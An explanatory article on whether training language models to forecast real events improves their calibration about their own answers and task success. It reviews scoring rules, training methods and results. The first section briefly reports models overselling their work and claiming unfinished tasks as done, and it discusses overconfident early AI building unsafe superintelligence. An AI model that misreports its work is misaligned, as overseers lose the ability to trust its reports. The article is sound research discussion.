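# Does training language models to forecast events improve their judgement of their own knowledge and abilities?

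## What is the question, and why might forecasting skill not carry over?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost anything, including the result of an election, the answer to a trivia question, or their own chance of fixing a piece of software. Researchers can train these models on the outcomes of real events until their probabilities are close to how often the events happen, which forecasters call calibration. This training is about the outside world, but it might still teach a model something about itself, since a model that has learned to give 60% instead of 95% for an election may have learned something about when to give 60% on other questions.

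The AI safety researcher Tim Hua wrote in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that he wanted developers to train truth-seeking AI systems. He thought forecasting was a reasonable benchmark for them, but worried that "being good forecasters" would not generalise to "being well calibrated about your own work."

That line was an aside. Hua's main claim was that overconfidence by the first transformative AI systems (those powerful enough to reshape society) is a neglected and possibly existential problem. Such a system might build a superintelligence or propose a new institution because it greatly overestimates how safe that would be. It could do this without bad aims, so research that looks for bad aims could miss the problem. Hua later narrowed the claim to one case, in which people use early systems to build superintelligence, as they probably will, and those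 systems overestimate their ability to make it safe. Tools that read a model's internal state may not help either, because that state would contain no hidden knowledge of the error.

### Would a capable system correct itself?

A commenter identified in the thread as JG rejected this worry. JG argued that any AI capable enough to threaten the world would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and could easily correct for it by lowering its confidence. JG added that building a superintelligence requires learning from many mistakes, and that a badly overconfident researcher, human or artificial, keeps putting effort into approaches that don't work.

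Another commenter, FS, agreed that the first dangerous systems would probably notice the problem, but doubted that they could fix it without losing some other ability that mattered more to them. FS also listed cases where self-correction would stall: true answers may be hard for the system to obtain, humans may spot a troublesome subclass of questions that the system does not distinguish from the rest, or the system may never have worked on a kind of question that seemed unimportant until the world changed. FS put the chance that the first dangerous systems learn from mistakes much less efficiently than people do at perhaps 30%. Hua replied that developers leave plenty of easy fixes undone, and that this one might arrive after the superintelligence does.

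Hua also thought that current models already show the fault, citing the researcher davidad's suggestion about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and a 2025 paper, *Martingale Score*. Davidad suggested that if the reward strengthens everything the model did in a successful run, including its mistakes, the model may become very sure that its actions are always right. *Martingale Score* measures how well a model's initial belief predicts its later updates. A perfect reasoner's updates should be unpredictable from its initial belief alone. A positive relation means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. This tendency, called entrenchment, is closely related to overconfidence but is measured differently.

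Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) come nearer to testing JG's claim in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered each model nine coding contracts in sequence, each of which earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure, and let the model see its earlier results. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet family and GPT-4.5, became less overconfident and earned much more. Others barely changed. Every model still expected to succeed more than half the time on contracts chosen so that it would succeed on exactly half. The models date from 2025 and had only nine contracts to learn from, so the result doesn't refute JG, but seeing their results clearly didn't automatically make the models notice their overconfidence.

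JG and Hua were also partly discussing different claims. JG meant general overconfidence, and granted that a system might stay overconfident only where checking is hard. That narrower case seems to me the one still in question, and Hua's argument depends on it.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one author's experience, and the models may be misreporting their work rather than misjudging it. JG's remedy needs a record of past estimates and their results. Automatic tests make such a record easy to build for coding, but none exists for a question like "will this safety plan work on a system nobody has built yet?", so calibration there would have to come from somewhere else. Training models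 to forecast world events, whose outcomes do become known, might provide it if the skill transfers.

### Four kinds of judgement

"Your own work" covers several judgements, and some lie much closer to forecasting than others.

An event forecast is a probability for something in the outside world that the model cannot yet know, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The model's own abilities don't affect the outcome.

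Answer confidence is the probability a model gives that its own answer is right. For example, a model asked what year a treaty ended a war might give a year and a confidence of 80%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the answer confidence of eleven models on six sets of questions. Their average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

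In success prediction, a model estimates its chance of completing a task, such as a 60% chance that it will fix a given bug so that all the tests pass. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, distinguish knowing a fact, such as the capital of France, from being able to repair a bug by editing files, running commands and testing the result. The repair depends on a long chain of steps, any of which can go wrong. Models are bad at predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models gave their estimates before taking any action. On one set of command-line tasks, the best-calibrated model overestimated its chance of success by 13 percentage points and the worst by 38.

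A capability self-estimate is broader still, because it covers a whole type of task or subject, as in "I can fix about 40% of bugs like these" or "I am better at chemistry than at law". Good confidence on individual answers does not guarantee a good self-estimate, even when that confidence is averaged over many answers. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compared two small models across seven multiple-choice subjects. The larger, Qwen3-4B, had the better confidence on individual questions, but its average confidence in each subject was a worse guide than the smaller model's to how its performance ranked across the subjects.

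Forecasting already contains one of these self-assessments. If the question is "will the bank cut rates?", the model only has to give a probability. If the question is "who will win the prize?", it has to name someone and then state how likely that name is to be right, which is answer confidence about the future. OpenForecaster, a model that the next section describes, learned from open-ended questions of this sort. Michael and colleagues built a test with the same double character: the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and states how likely the guess is to fall within so many years of the truth. So the step from open-ended forecasting to answer confidence on settled facts is short. The step to success prediction is longer, because the model now needs to know how it will behave over many actions. (Task success is also a future event, though, and one commenter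 on Hua's post proposed adding things like unit-test results to the forecasting questions.)

Each kind of transfer would need different evidence. Better forecasts on new kinds of event would show broad forecasting skill, but not whether self-assessment had improved. To test answer confidence, researchers must compare the model's confidence on questions with settled answers before and after training that contained only events. To test success prediction, they must record the model's estimate of its chance of success at a task and then run it on that task. To test capability self-estimates, they must ask the model for its success rate in each of several fields, measure the actual rates, and check whether the estimates have moved closer to them after training or at least ranked the fields more accurately.

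Calibration can improve just because accuracy does, so accuracy needs to be tracked too. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes an old experiment in which people who learned to tell European from American handwriting became better calibrated. They got 71% right, compared with 51% for an untrained group. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and much less so on easier ones, so their calibration improved because training had made the questions easier. A model that learns facts from its forecasting training could likewise become better calibrated without getting better at judging what it knows.

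### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability turn out to be true. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate claims that turn out to be true from those that don't. Stone and Opel illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but the predictions don't help anyone tell which children will be boys.

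The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (*f* − *d*)² over all cases, where *f* is the stated probability and *d* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is best, and a forecaster who always states 50% gets 0.25. Some papers change the score so that higher is better. The score is useful because it rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

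Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. To compute it, researchers sort cases into groups (usually ten) by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a study of forecasting training, reports ECE for world events this way, so the same measure works for both forecasts and self-assessments. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers also subtract accuracy from average confidence and call the result overconfidence.

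AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case that came true had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Only the order matters, so a model could halve every probability it states and keep the same AUROC.

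Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks and complete 50. Model A puts its chance of success at 50% on every task. Model B puts it at 90% on the 50 tasks it completes and 70% on the 50 it fails.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability on the 50 successes | 50% | 90% |
| Stated probability on the 50 failures | 50% | 70% |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.40 |
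| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A misses by 0.5 each time, so its average squared error is 0.25. Model B misses by 0.1 on the successes and 0.7 on the failures. The squares are 0.01 and 0.49, which also average 0.25. B's ECE is the average of its 10-point gap on the successes and its 70-point gap on the failures.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, apply to models' ratings of themselves, shows how the tie comes about. The score equals calibration error, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. For A that is 0 − 0 + 0.25. For B it is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25. (The calibration error here squares the gaps, so it differs from ECE.)

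Anyone who had seen B's record could read 90% as "yes" and 70% as "no" and have a perfect predictor, whereas no reinterpretation of A's numbers can distinguish one task from another. JG's advice to adjust the confidence down only partly helps B. Subtracting 30 points from each of B's numbers gives 60% and 40%, which makes its average confidence exactly right and lowers its Brier score to 0.16, but leaves its ECE at 0.40.

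Forecasting training could therefore transfer in two ways. It might teach a model to give more moderate probabilities everywhere, which would lower its ECE on many tasks where it is overconfident but add no self-knowledge. Or it might teach the model to recognise signs that a particular answer or task will go wrong, which would raise its AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues ran a check that can distinguish these effects, though they tested a change of prompt rather than forecasting training. They asked models to look for bugs in a proposed software fix before estimating whether it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good fixes (0.11) and bad ones (0.12), which is a general shift, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave far better calibration than the new prompt did. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more on the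 bad fixes, which hints that they recognised some of the failures, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant.

### Calibration training in people

Psychologists have trained people's probability judgements for decades, and their results give some reason to share Hua's doubt. Stone and Opel taught one group of volunteers about art history and told another how well calibrated their judgements had been. The feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination, while the lessons improved discrimination but made overconfidence worse. These results don't apply directly to language models, because outcome-based training gives a model a reward for each question rather than lessons or a summary of its record. Stone and Opel distinguish that kind of feedback from both of the kinds they tested.

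The skill may not carry over to new material. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that their training generalised modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 54 current and recent petroleum students for ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. One group received feedback on general-knowledge questions, and its ranges contained the true value 42% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. On petroleum questions the same group managed 50%, but students who received no feedback did just as well, so the feedback does not appear to have helped there. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues suspect that people failed to recognise the new questions as the same problem, even though the format was identical.

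*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a more encouraging result. Under 30 minutes of generic training modestly improved business students' forecasts of American college football games. But this shows general exercises helping with forecasting, and the question here is whether training language models to forecast improves their judgement of their own knowledge and abilities.

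People are an imperfect guide to language models. Hua noted that a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text, should already make it well calibrated about those fragments. If so, developers may only need to draw out an existing ability, and forecasting training could be one way to do that.

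## How are language models trained on the outcomes of events?

A language model learns about the world from text that its developers collected up to some date. Researchers can therefore ask it to forecast events that happened after that date, check its forecasts immediately against the known outcomes, and adjust the model accordingly. Nobody has to write out how a good forecaster would have reasoned.

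Language models are trained on the outcomes of events using reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well in maths and coding, where a program can check the answer. Forecasts are harder to check, because a forecaster can be right to give an event an 80% chance even if it doesn't happen.

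### Writing the questions and removing the answers

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 that a program had written. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. *Future-as-Label*, by some of the same researchers, generates questions from news published up to a chosen date instead of taking them from a betting site. A second model, which can read later news, determines what happened. The second model never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but can't reward the forecaster for agreeing with it.

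Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained their model, OpenForecaster, on questions with no fixed list of answers, which they generated from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article. Another threw out 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and kept the best remaining question from each article. After further filters removed leaked answers, numerical answers and events from before 2024, 52,183 questions remained, about 7% of those first written. Their method produced, for example, the question of who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answers are short, and nearly two-thirds are names of people or places.

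A question is useful only if the model can't look up or remember the answer. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leaks of the answer in the material given to a model with the question from leaks in the text it was originally trained on.

Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, even though Chandak and colleagues had told the question-writing model not to reveal it. Rewriting or rejecting questions removed about 90% of these leaks, and a plain text search caught the rest. When the researchers trained the model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. News articles can also leak answers, because publishers update old pages and search engines rank them using later information. The researchers therefore used fixed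 monthly snapshots of the news and withheld everything from the last month before a question resolved.

Turtel and colleagues guarded against a subtler leak by keeping only test questions whose original closing date had already passed. If a question asks whether something will happen before December and has already resolved by June, the event probably happened. A set of resolved questions collected in June would therefore contain too many events that happened.

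Leaks from the original training text are harder to rule out. The developers of Qwen3, the model family behind OpenForecaster, have not published the cutoff date of that text. When asked for the date, Qwen3 gives inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024, while the training questions cover January 2024 to April 2025. Chandak and colleagues accept the risk of leaks in training but test only on events from May 2025 onwards, after Qwen3's release. If the original text covered an event from early 2024, the model may partly recall the outcome and have to judge how far to trust that memory, instead of forecasting. Some of OpenForecaster's training may therefore have been direct practice at answer confidence about settled facts, the skill to which forecasting is supposed to transfer.

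### Forecasts, rewards and updates

Given a question and some news, the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It does this several times per question, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. *Future-as-Label* uses four attempts and OpenForecaster eight. Each attempt gets a reward based on the outcome, and training makes the full reasoning and final probability more likely if the reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. This is a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training models to reason.

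Turtel and colleagues use the Brier score with its sign reversed as the reward. Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, giving 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. The 80% forecast is 0.26 above the average, so training reinforces it most, while the 20% forecast is 0.34 below and is discouraged most.

*Future-as-Label* scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for one who gives 50%. Under the Brier score, the losses are 0.98 and 0.25.

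Researchers disagree about whether to train a model on the same question more than once. Turtel and colleagues used each question once, in date order, because repetition led to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect learned what had happened. Chandak and colleagues trained on their questions five times and still got better forecasts on later events. They also found no notable difference between date order and random order. Their questions have many possible answers and their data differ from Turtel's, so both results may hold.

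The whole procedure can also run in real time. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models search the web every evening and forecast about 500 events due to resolve the next day. The following evening, their system collected the outcomes, assigned the rewards and updated the models. The answers could not leak, because nobody knew them when the models made their forecasts. On average, the system lost 36% of the questions because their outcomes were not yet available when it looked for them. Three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model) generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and ECE over eight days of training. However, the models could visit betting sites, so they may partly have learned to find and copy the crowd's odds.

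### What a single outcome can teach

An event either happens or doesn't, so its outcome can't show that 70% was the right forecast. If the event happens, a forecast of 100% would have received a higher reward. The four attempts from the example above show how training can still work. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group's average, and then each attempt's mean difference when the event's true chance is 70%.

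| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Mean at a true chance of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.08 |

Any single outcome favours either the highest or the lowest forecast, but on average the two forecasts closest to 70% gain equally and the 20% forecast loses. Each event resolves only once, but the model sees many events with similar evidence, and from these it can learn what probability to give for each kind of evidence.

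The averages only help if there are enough outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with events whose probabilities he had set. He took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage, so a problem with the answer 40 became an event with a 40% chance. He then trained a small model in three ways. The first version learned from the true answers. The second learned only from the result of a weighted coin flip, which for the problem with the answer 40 would be 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. He rewarded the third only for formatting its answer correctly, so it learned nothing about the problems.

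The version with true answers ended up giving the original answer 75% of the time, and the format-only version about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged about 65% after 512 examples, slightly worse than the format-only version. That gap is only about as large as the usual variation between coin-flip runs, and one run came much closer to the version with true answers. Still, Levy concluded that the noise was harmful in most cases. He thought models could probably learn from outcomes, but that true probabilities would make training faster by orders of magnitude.

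The true probabilities of real events are unknown, so Levy used the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions as substitutes. After training on these prices, small models gave forecasts closer to the market's than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. When he trained models on actual outcomes instead, they learned to answer 50% to every question.

That failure seems to conflict with the success of Turtel and colleagues, who also trained on outcomes. They had at least 10,000 questions, about twenty times as many examples as Levy's coin-flip runs, which may explain part of the difference. The other likely cause is Levy's update rule. In an October 2026 note, he wrote that he had left in a step that later research had shown to damage calibration, and that this weakened his results on outcomes.

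### A standard training step that breaks calibration

After subtracting the group's average reward, the usual form of GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, but in forecasting it also changes which probability the model learns to state.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and the model's attempts are split evenly between 70% and 90%. Both forecasts are ten percentage points off, so training should favour neither. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.04 above the average of the attempts. If it doesn't, the same forecast scores 0.16 below the average. The gain is four times as likely as the loss and a quarter as large, so the two cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, turns these into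 a gain of 1 and a loss of 1. The 90% forecast then comes out 0.6 ahead on average, and the model learns to be overconfident, because a confident miss no longer counts for more than a confident hit.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for questions with any number of outcomes. With large groups of attempts, training pushes the model's forecast for each outcome towards the true probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the forecasts add up to 100%. In the example, 0.8 ÷ 0.04 is 20 and 0.2 ÷ 0.16 is 1.25, so the target moves from 80% to about 94%. With three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another. Subtracting the average reward doesn't move the target, because it changes only the size of the expected update.

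Ye and colleagues then compared training the model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the logarithmic score. In both cases the division made the forecasts steadily worse on both scores, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. The probabilities became too extreme, and most of the damage was to calibration rather than discrimination.

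Turtel and colleagues had already seen this in practice. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model wrote that this was very unlikely and then gave it a probability of zero. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. But removing the division also made the model start switching between English and Chinese and writing gibberish. The researchers added penalties that reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

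### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

Open-ended questions require a model to state its confidence in its own answer, but most of these systems learned from yes/no questions, which don't. If one model names Yulia Svyrydenko as Ukraine's next prime minister and another names somebody else, they should state different confidences even if they have read the same articles. OpenForecaster is rewarded for judging its own answers, which Turtel and colleagues' model never has to do.

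Yes/no questions also reward lucky guesses more often than open-ended questions do. A model with worthless reasoning still answers about half of yes/no questions correctly, and training then reinforces that reasoning. The model will seldom guess the right answer to an open-ended question, such as who will become prime minister. Chandak and colleagues chose open-ended questions partly for this reason, but they added 2,000 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus because their model needed practice in both formats.

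Open-ended forecasting still differs somewhat from judging confidence in answers about settled facts. A forecaster may be unsure because it lacks information that others have, or because nobody can know the outcome yet. Only the first kind of doubt applies to settled questions. A model that learned to state low confidence because the future is unpredictable could therefore become too cautious about facts, unless it also learned to distinguish the two kinds of doubt.

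### The reward for open-ended forecasts

To score a single answer with a stated confidence *q*, Chandak and colleagues start from the Brier score for questions with many possible outcomes. They treat the model as giving zero to every answer it didn't name, reverse the sign and add 1. The score is then 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. Higher is better, and an answer with zero confidence always scores 0. (RLCR, a training method that a later section covers, uses the same formula on questions that aren't about the future.)

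Suppose that the answer has a true chance *p* of being right. The expected score is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The remaining term, *p*², depends only on how likely the answer is to be right. So a model scores highest by finding the most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right.

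The weakness of this reward is that *p*² hardly rises with *p* when *p* is small. Improving an answer's chance of being correct from 50% to 55% raises the expected reward by 0.0525, while improving it from 5% to 10% raises it by only 0.0075. On hard questions, the reward therefore gives the model very little incentive to look for a better guess. It also gives little incentive to guess at all, since a guess with an accurately stated 5% chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.0025, compared with 0 for no guess.

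Early versions of OpenForecaster behaved much as this arithmetic implies. When trained with the Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, about 40% of the time, instead of attempting questions where it had low confidence of success. These responses were calibrated, because "Unknown" is never the right answer and the model gave it almost no chance of being right.

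Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a right answer. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still does best by stating its honest confidence, but the expected reward at that confidence becomes *p* + *p*². Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% now adds 0.0575 to the expected reward, more than seven times as much as before. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On a validation set of 207 questions, the combined reward produced more right answers than the Brier reward alone and an equally good Brier score. When the researchers rewarded accuracy alone, stated confidence had no effect on the reward, and the model's average Brier score fell below zero, the score it would have got by stating zero confidence every time.

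### How much the forecasts improve

Forecasting training clearly improves forecasts of new events. The two studies in the table use the ordinary Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Model and test | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues: 14-billion-parameter model, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
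| *Future-as-Label*: Qwen3-32B, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label*: Qwen3-32B, 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

Turtel and colleagues' final model combines seven forecasts for each question. It beat OpenAI's o1, a far larger model that was then among the best available, which had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093. It did not beat the Polymarket price, which had a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043. The researchers also simulated betting one share on every question, and their model made $52 while o1 made $39. This suggests that the model's forecasts contained some information that the market price did not reflect, even though the price was the better forecast overall.

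Training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score on the Metaculus questions by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also outperformed Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size, which scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped, so the improvement from training did not come from averaging out random variation.

However, the untrained model forecast poorly. Its Brier score was almost the same as the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, and its logarithmic score was worse than that forecast's. Much of the later gain could have come from more moderate probabilities. The untrained model's average gap of 0.218 between confidence and accuracy implies an average squared gap of at least 0.047, because the mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. Correcting its probabilities alone could therefore have lowered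 its Brier score to about 0.20. Training lowered it to 0.18. *Future-as-Label* does not measure discrimination separately, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from better-scaled probabilities and how much from better judgement.

Ye and colleagues come closer to separating the sources of improvement. Their system, AlphaBet, searches for its own evidence, forecasts the same event on several dates and is rewarded for each forecast. Their Brier score adds up the errors on all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Training improved GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of events on which it favoured the right outcome from 41.6% to 50.5%. With one forecast date per event, the score improved only to 0.668.

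To find out where the improvement came from, they saved the articles that the model had found before and after training and gave each set to several models that could not search. These models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training than with those found before. The trained model did better than the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is the part that might carry over to a model's judgements about itself.

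Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster, which has only 8 billion parameters, on 302 open-ended questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets they had not used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about fifteen times as many parameters, and answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B. Training on the same data raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster beat several larger models but was well behind GPT-OSS-120B. Its calibration also improved on questions that aren't about the future, which the next section examines.

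Other results suggest that the skill is narrower than these scores imply. Chandak and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities for related events were consistent, and measured contradictions by how much a bettor could win by exploiting them. Contradictions fell by 15% overall, according to the detailed results (the main text of the paper gives 44%). But they rose by 46% on one of the ten checks, which tests whether the probability of an event and the probability that it won't happen add up to 100%. This is one of the simplest rules of probability, and a model that had learned to handle uncertainty in general should have become better at following it.

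The effect of the training may also depend on how the model gets its evidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, in which the model reads articles selected for it, and then let the model do its own searching. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of questions but rose from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other, although the margins of error overlap. The model used its research tools about 8 times per forecast, down from 12 before training, so it had less evidence. If a forecasting skill helps less when the model has to find its own articles, it may not transfer to predicting success at long tasks.

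### AI forecasters and people in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, compared with a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

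The comparison with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, is less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. However, the superforecasters last gave their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems are being compared with the superforecasters' performance at a single point in time. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

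The leading systems usually combine web searches and several models, so their success doesn't show how much outcome-based training contributes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. He also says AI forecasters haven't yet been shown to do well on some kinds of question. About a year before he wrote, for example, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

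Human and AI forecasters also do poorly at predicting progress in AI. Alexander notes that the best of both have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. For a language model, predicting AI progress is the kind of event forecasting closest to estimating its own abilities.

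## Does forecasting training improve confidence on questions that are not about the future?

Forecasting training improved calibration on other kinds of questions in the one experiment that has tested this directly. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on world events, then tested it on three standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, without giving it articles to consult. SimpleQA has short factual questions that are hard for language models, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. OpenForecaster was better calibrated on all three than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from.

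Chandak and colleagues show the improvement in a chart but do not give its size in the text. Their description of it has also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract for the NeurIPS conference, they reported that training on events reduced hallucinations (false answers presented as fact) on SimpleQA. In *Curating the Future*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference, they report better calibration on benchmarks they call "unrelated". The calibration claim is more useful here, because a model can hallucinate less just by declining to answer more often.

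### How far the skill had to travel

The subject of the questions changed greatly between training and testing, but the task probably changed very little. In training, the model gave a short answer and the probability that it was right. The model was told to maximize its Brier score, which the prompt explained. On the benchmarks it apparently gave a probability with each answer too, since Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer whose probability is below 10% with "I do not know". In the model card, *OpenForecaster-8B*, the developers advise users to ask for confidence explicitly. It is unknown whether the model is also more careful when nobody asks it for a number, for example when choosing between "probably" and "certainly" in a normal conversation.

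During training, the model had also sometimes answered from memory alone, because each question came with between zero and five excerpts from news articles, chosen at random.

Some of the forecasting questions were also barely about the future. One asked which country would host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, although governments had settled this by the end of 2023. A question in the validation set asked which agency drivers in Northern Ireland would apply to for a replacement licence by 31 July 2025. The answer had been the DVA for years. Qwen3-8B answered DVLA, the agency for the rest of the United Kingdom, with 70% confidence. After training, it gave the same wrong answer with 20% confidence.

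This is the kind of improvement we would hope to see on SimpleQA, but it occurred on a question that counts as forecasting. The benchmark result is therefore fairly good evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects. It is weaker evidence that practice at predicting the future teaches a model how far to trust its memory, because the training probably included some practice at judging that.

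To help on SimpleQA, a skill learned in forecasting has to carry over to a different kind of evidence. When a model makes a forecast from five articles, much of the evidence is in the text, where any other model could read it too. On SimpleQA, the evidence is in the model's own memory, and the model has to judge whether it produced a name because the name is correct or merely because it sounds plausible.

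A cleaner test would use a model that could not have remembered any of its training answers. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air only on forecasts dated after the model's release, so the outcomes could not have been in its original training data. If that model became better calibrated on SimpleQA, practice at recalling facts could not explain the improvement. However, they evaluated it on two forecasting benchmarks rather than SimpleQA. *Future-as-Label* also reports its gains on forecasting questions.

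### Lower confidence or better judgement?

A model's calibration can improve without the model getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 10% of a set of hard questions right and gives every answer 60% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6², or 0.34. If after training it gets the same questions right but gives every answer 10% confidence, its Brier score falls to 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09.

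| | Always states 60% | Always states 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 10% |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0.50 | 0 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model is now perfectly calibrated, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its new confidence can help someone decide whether to rely on the model at all, but not which answers to check.

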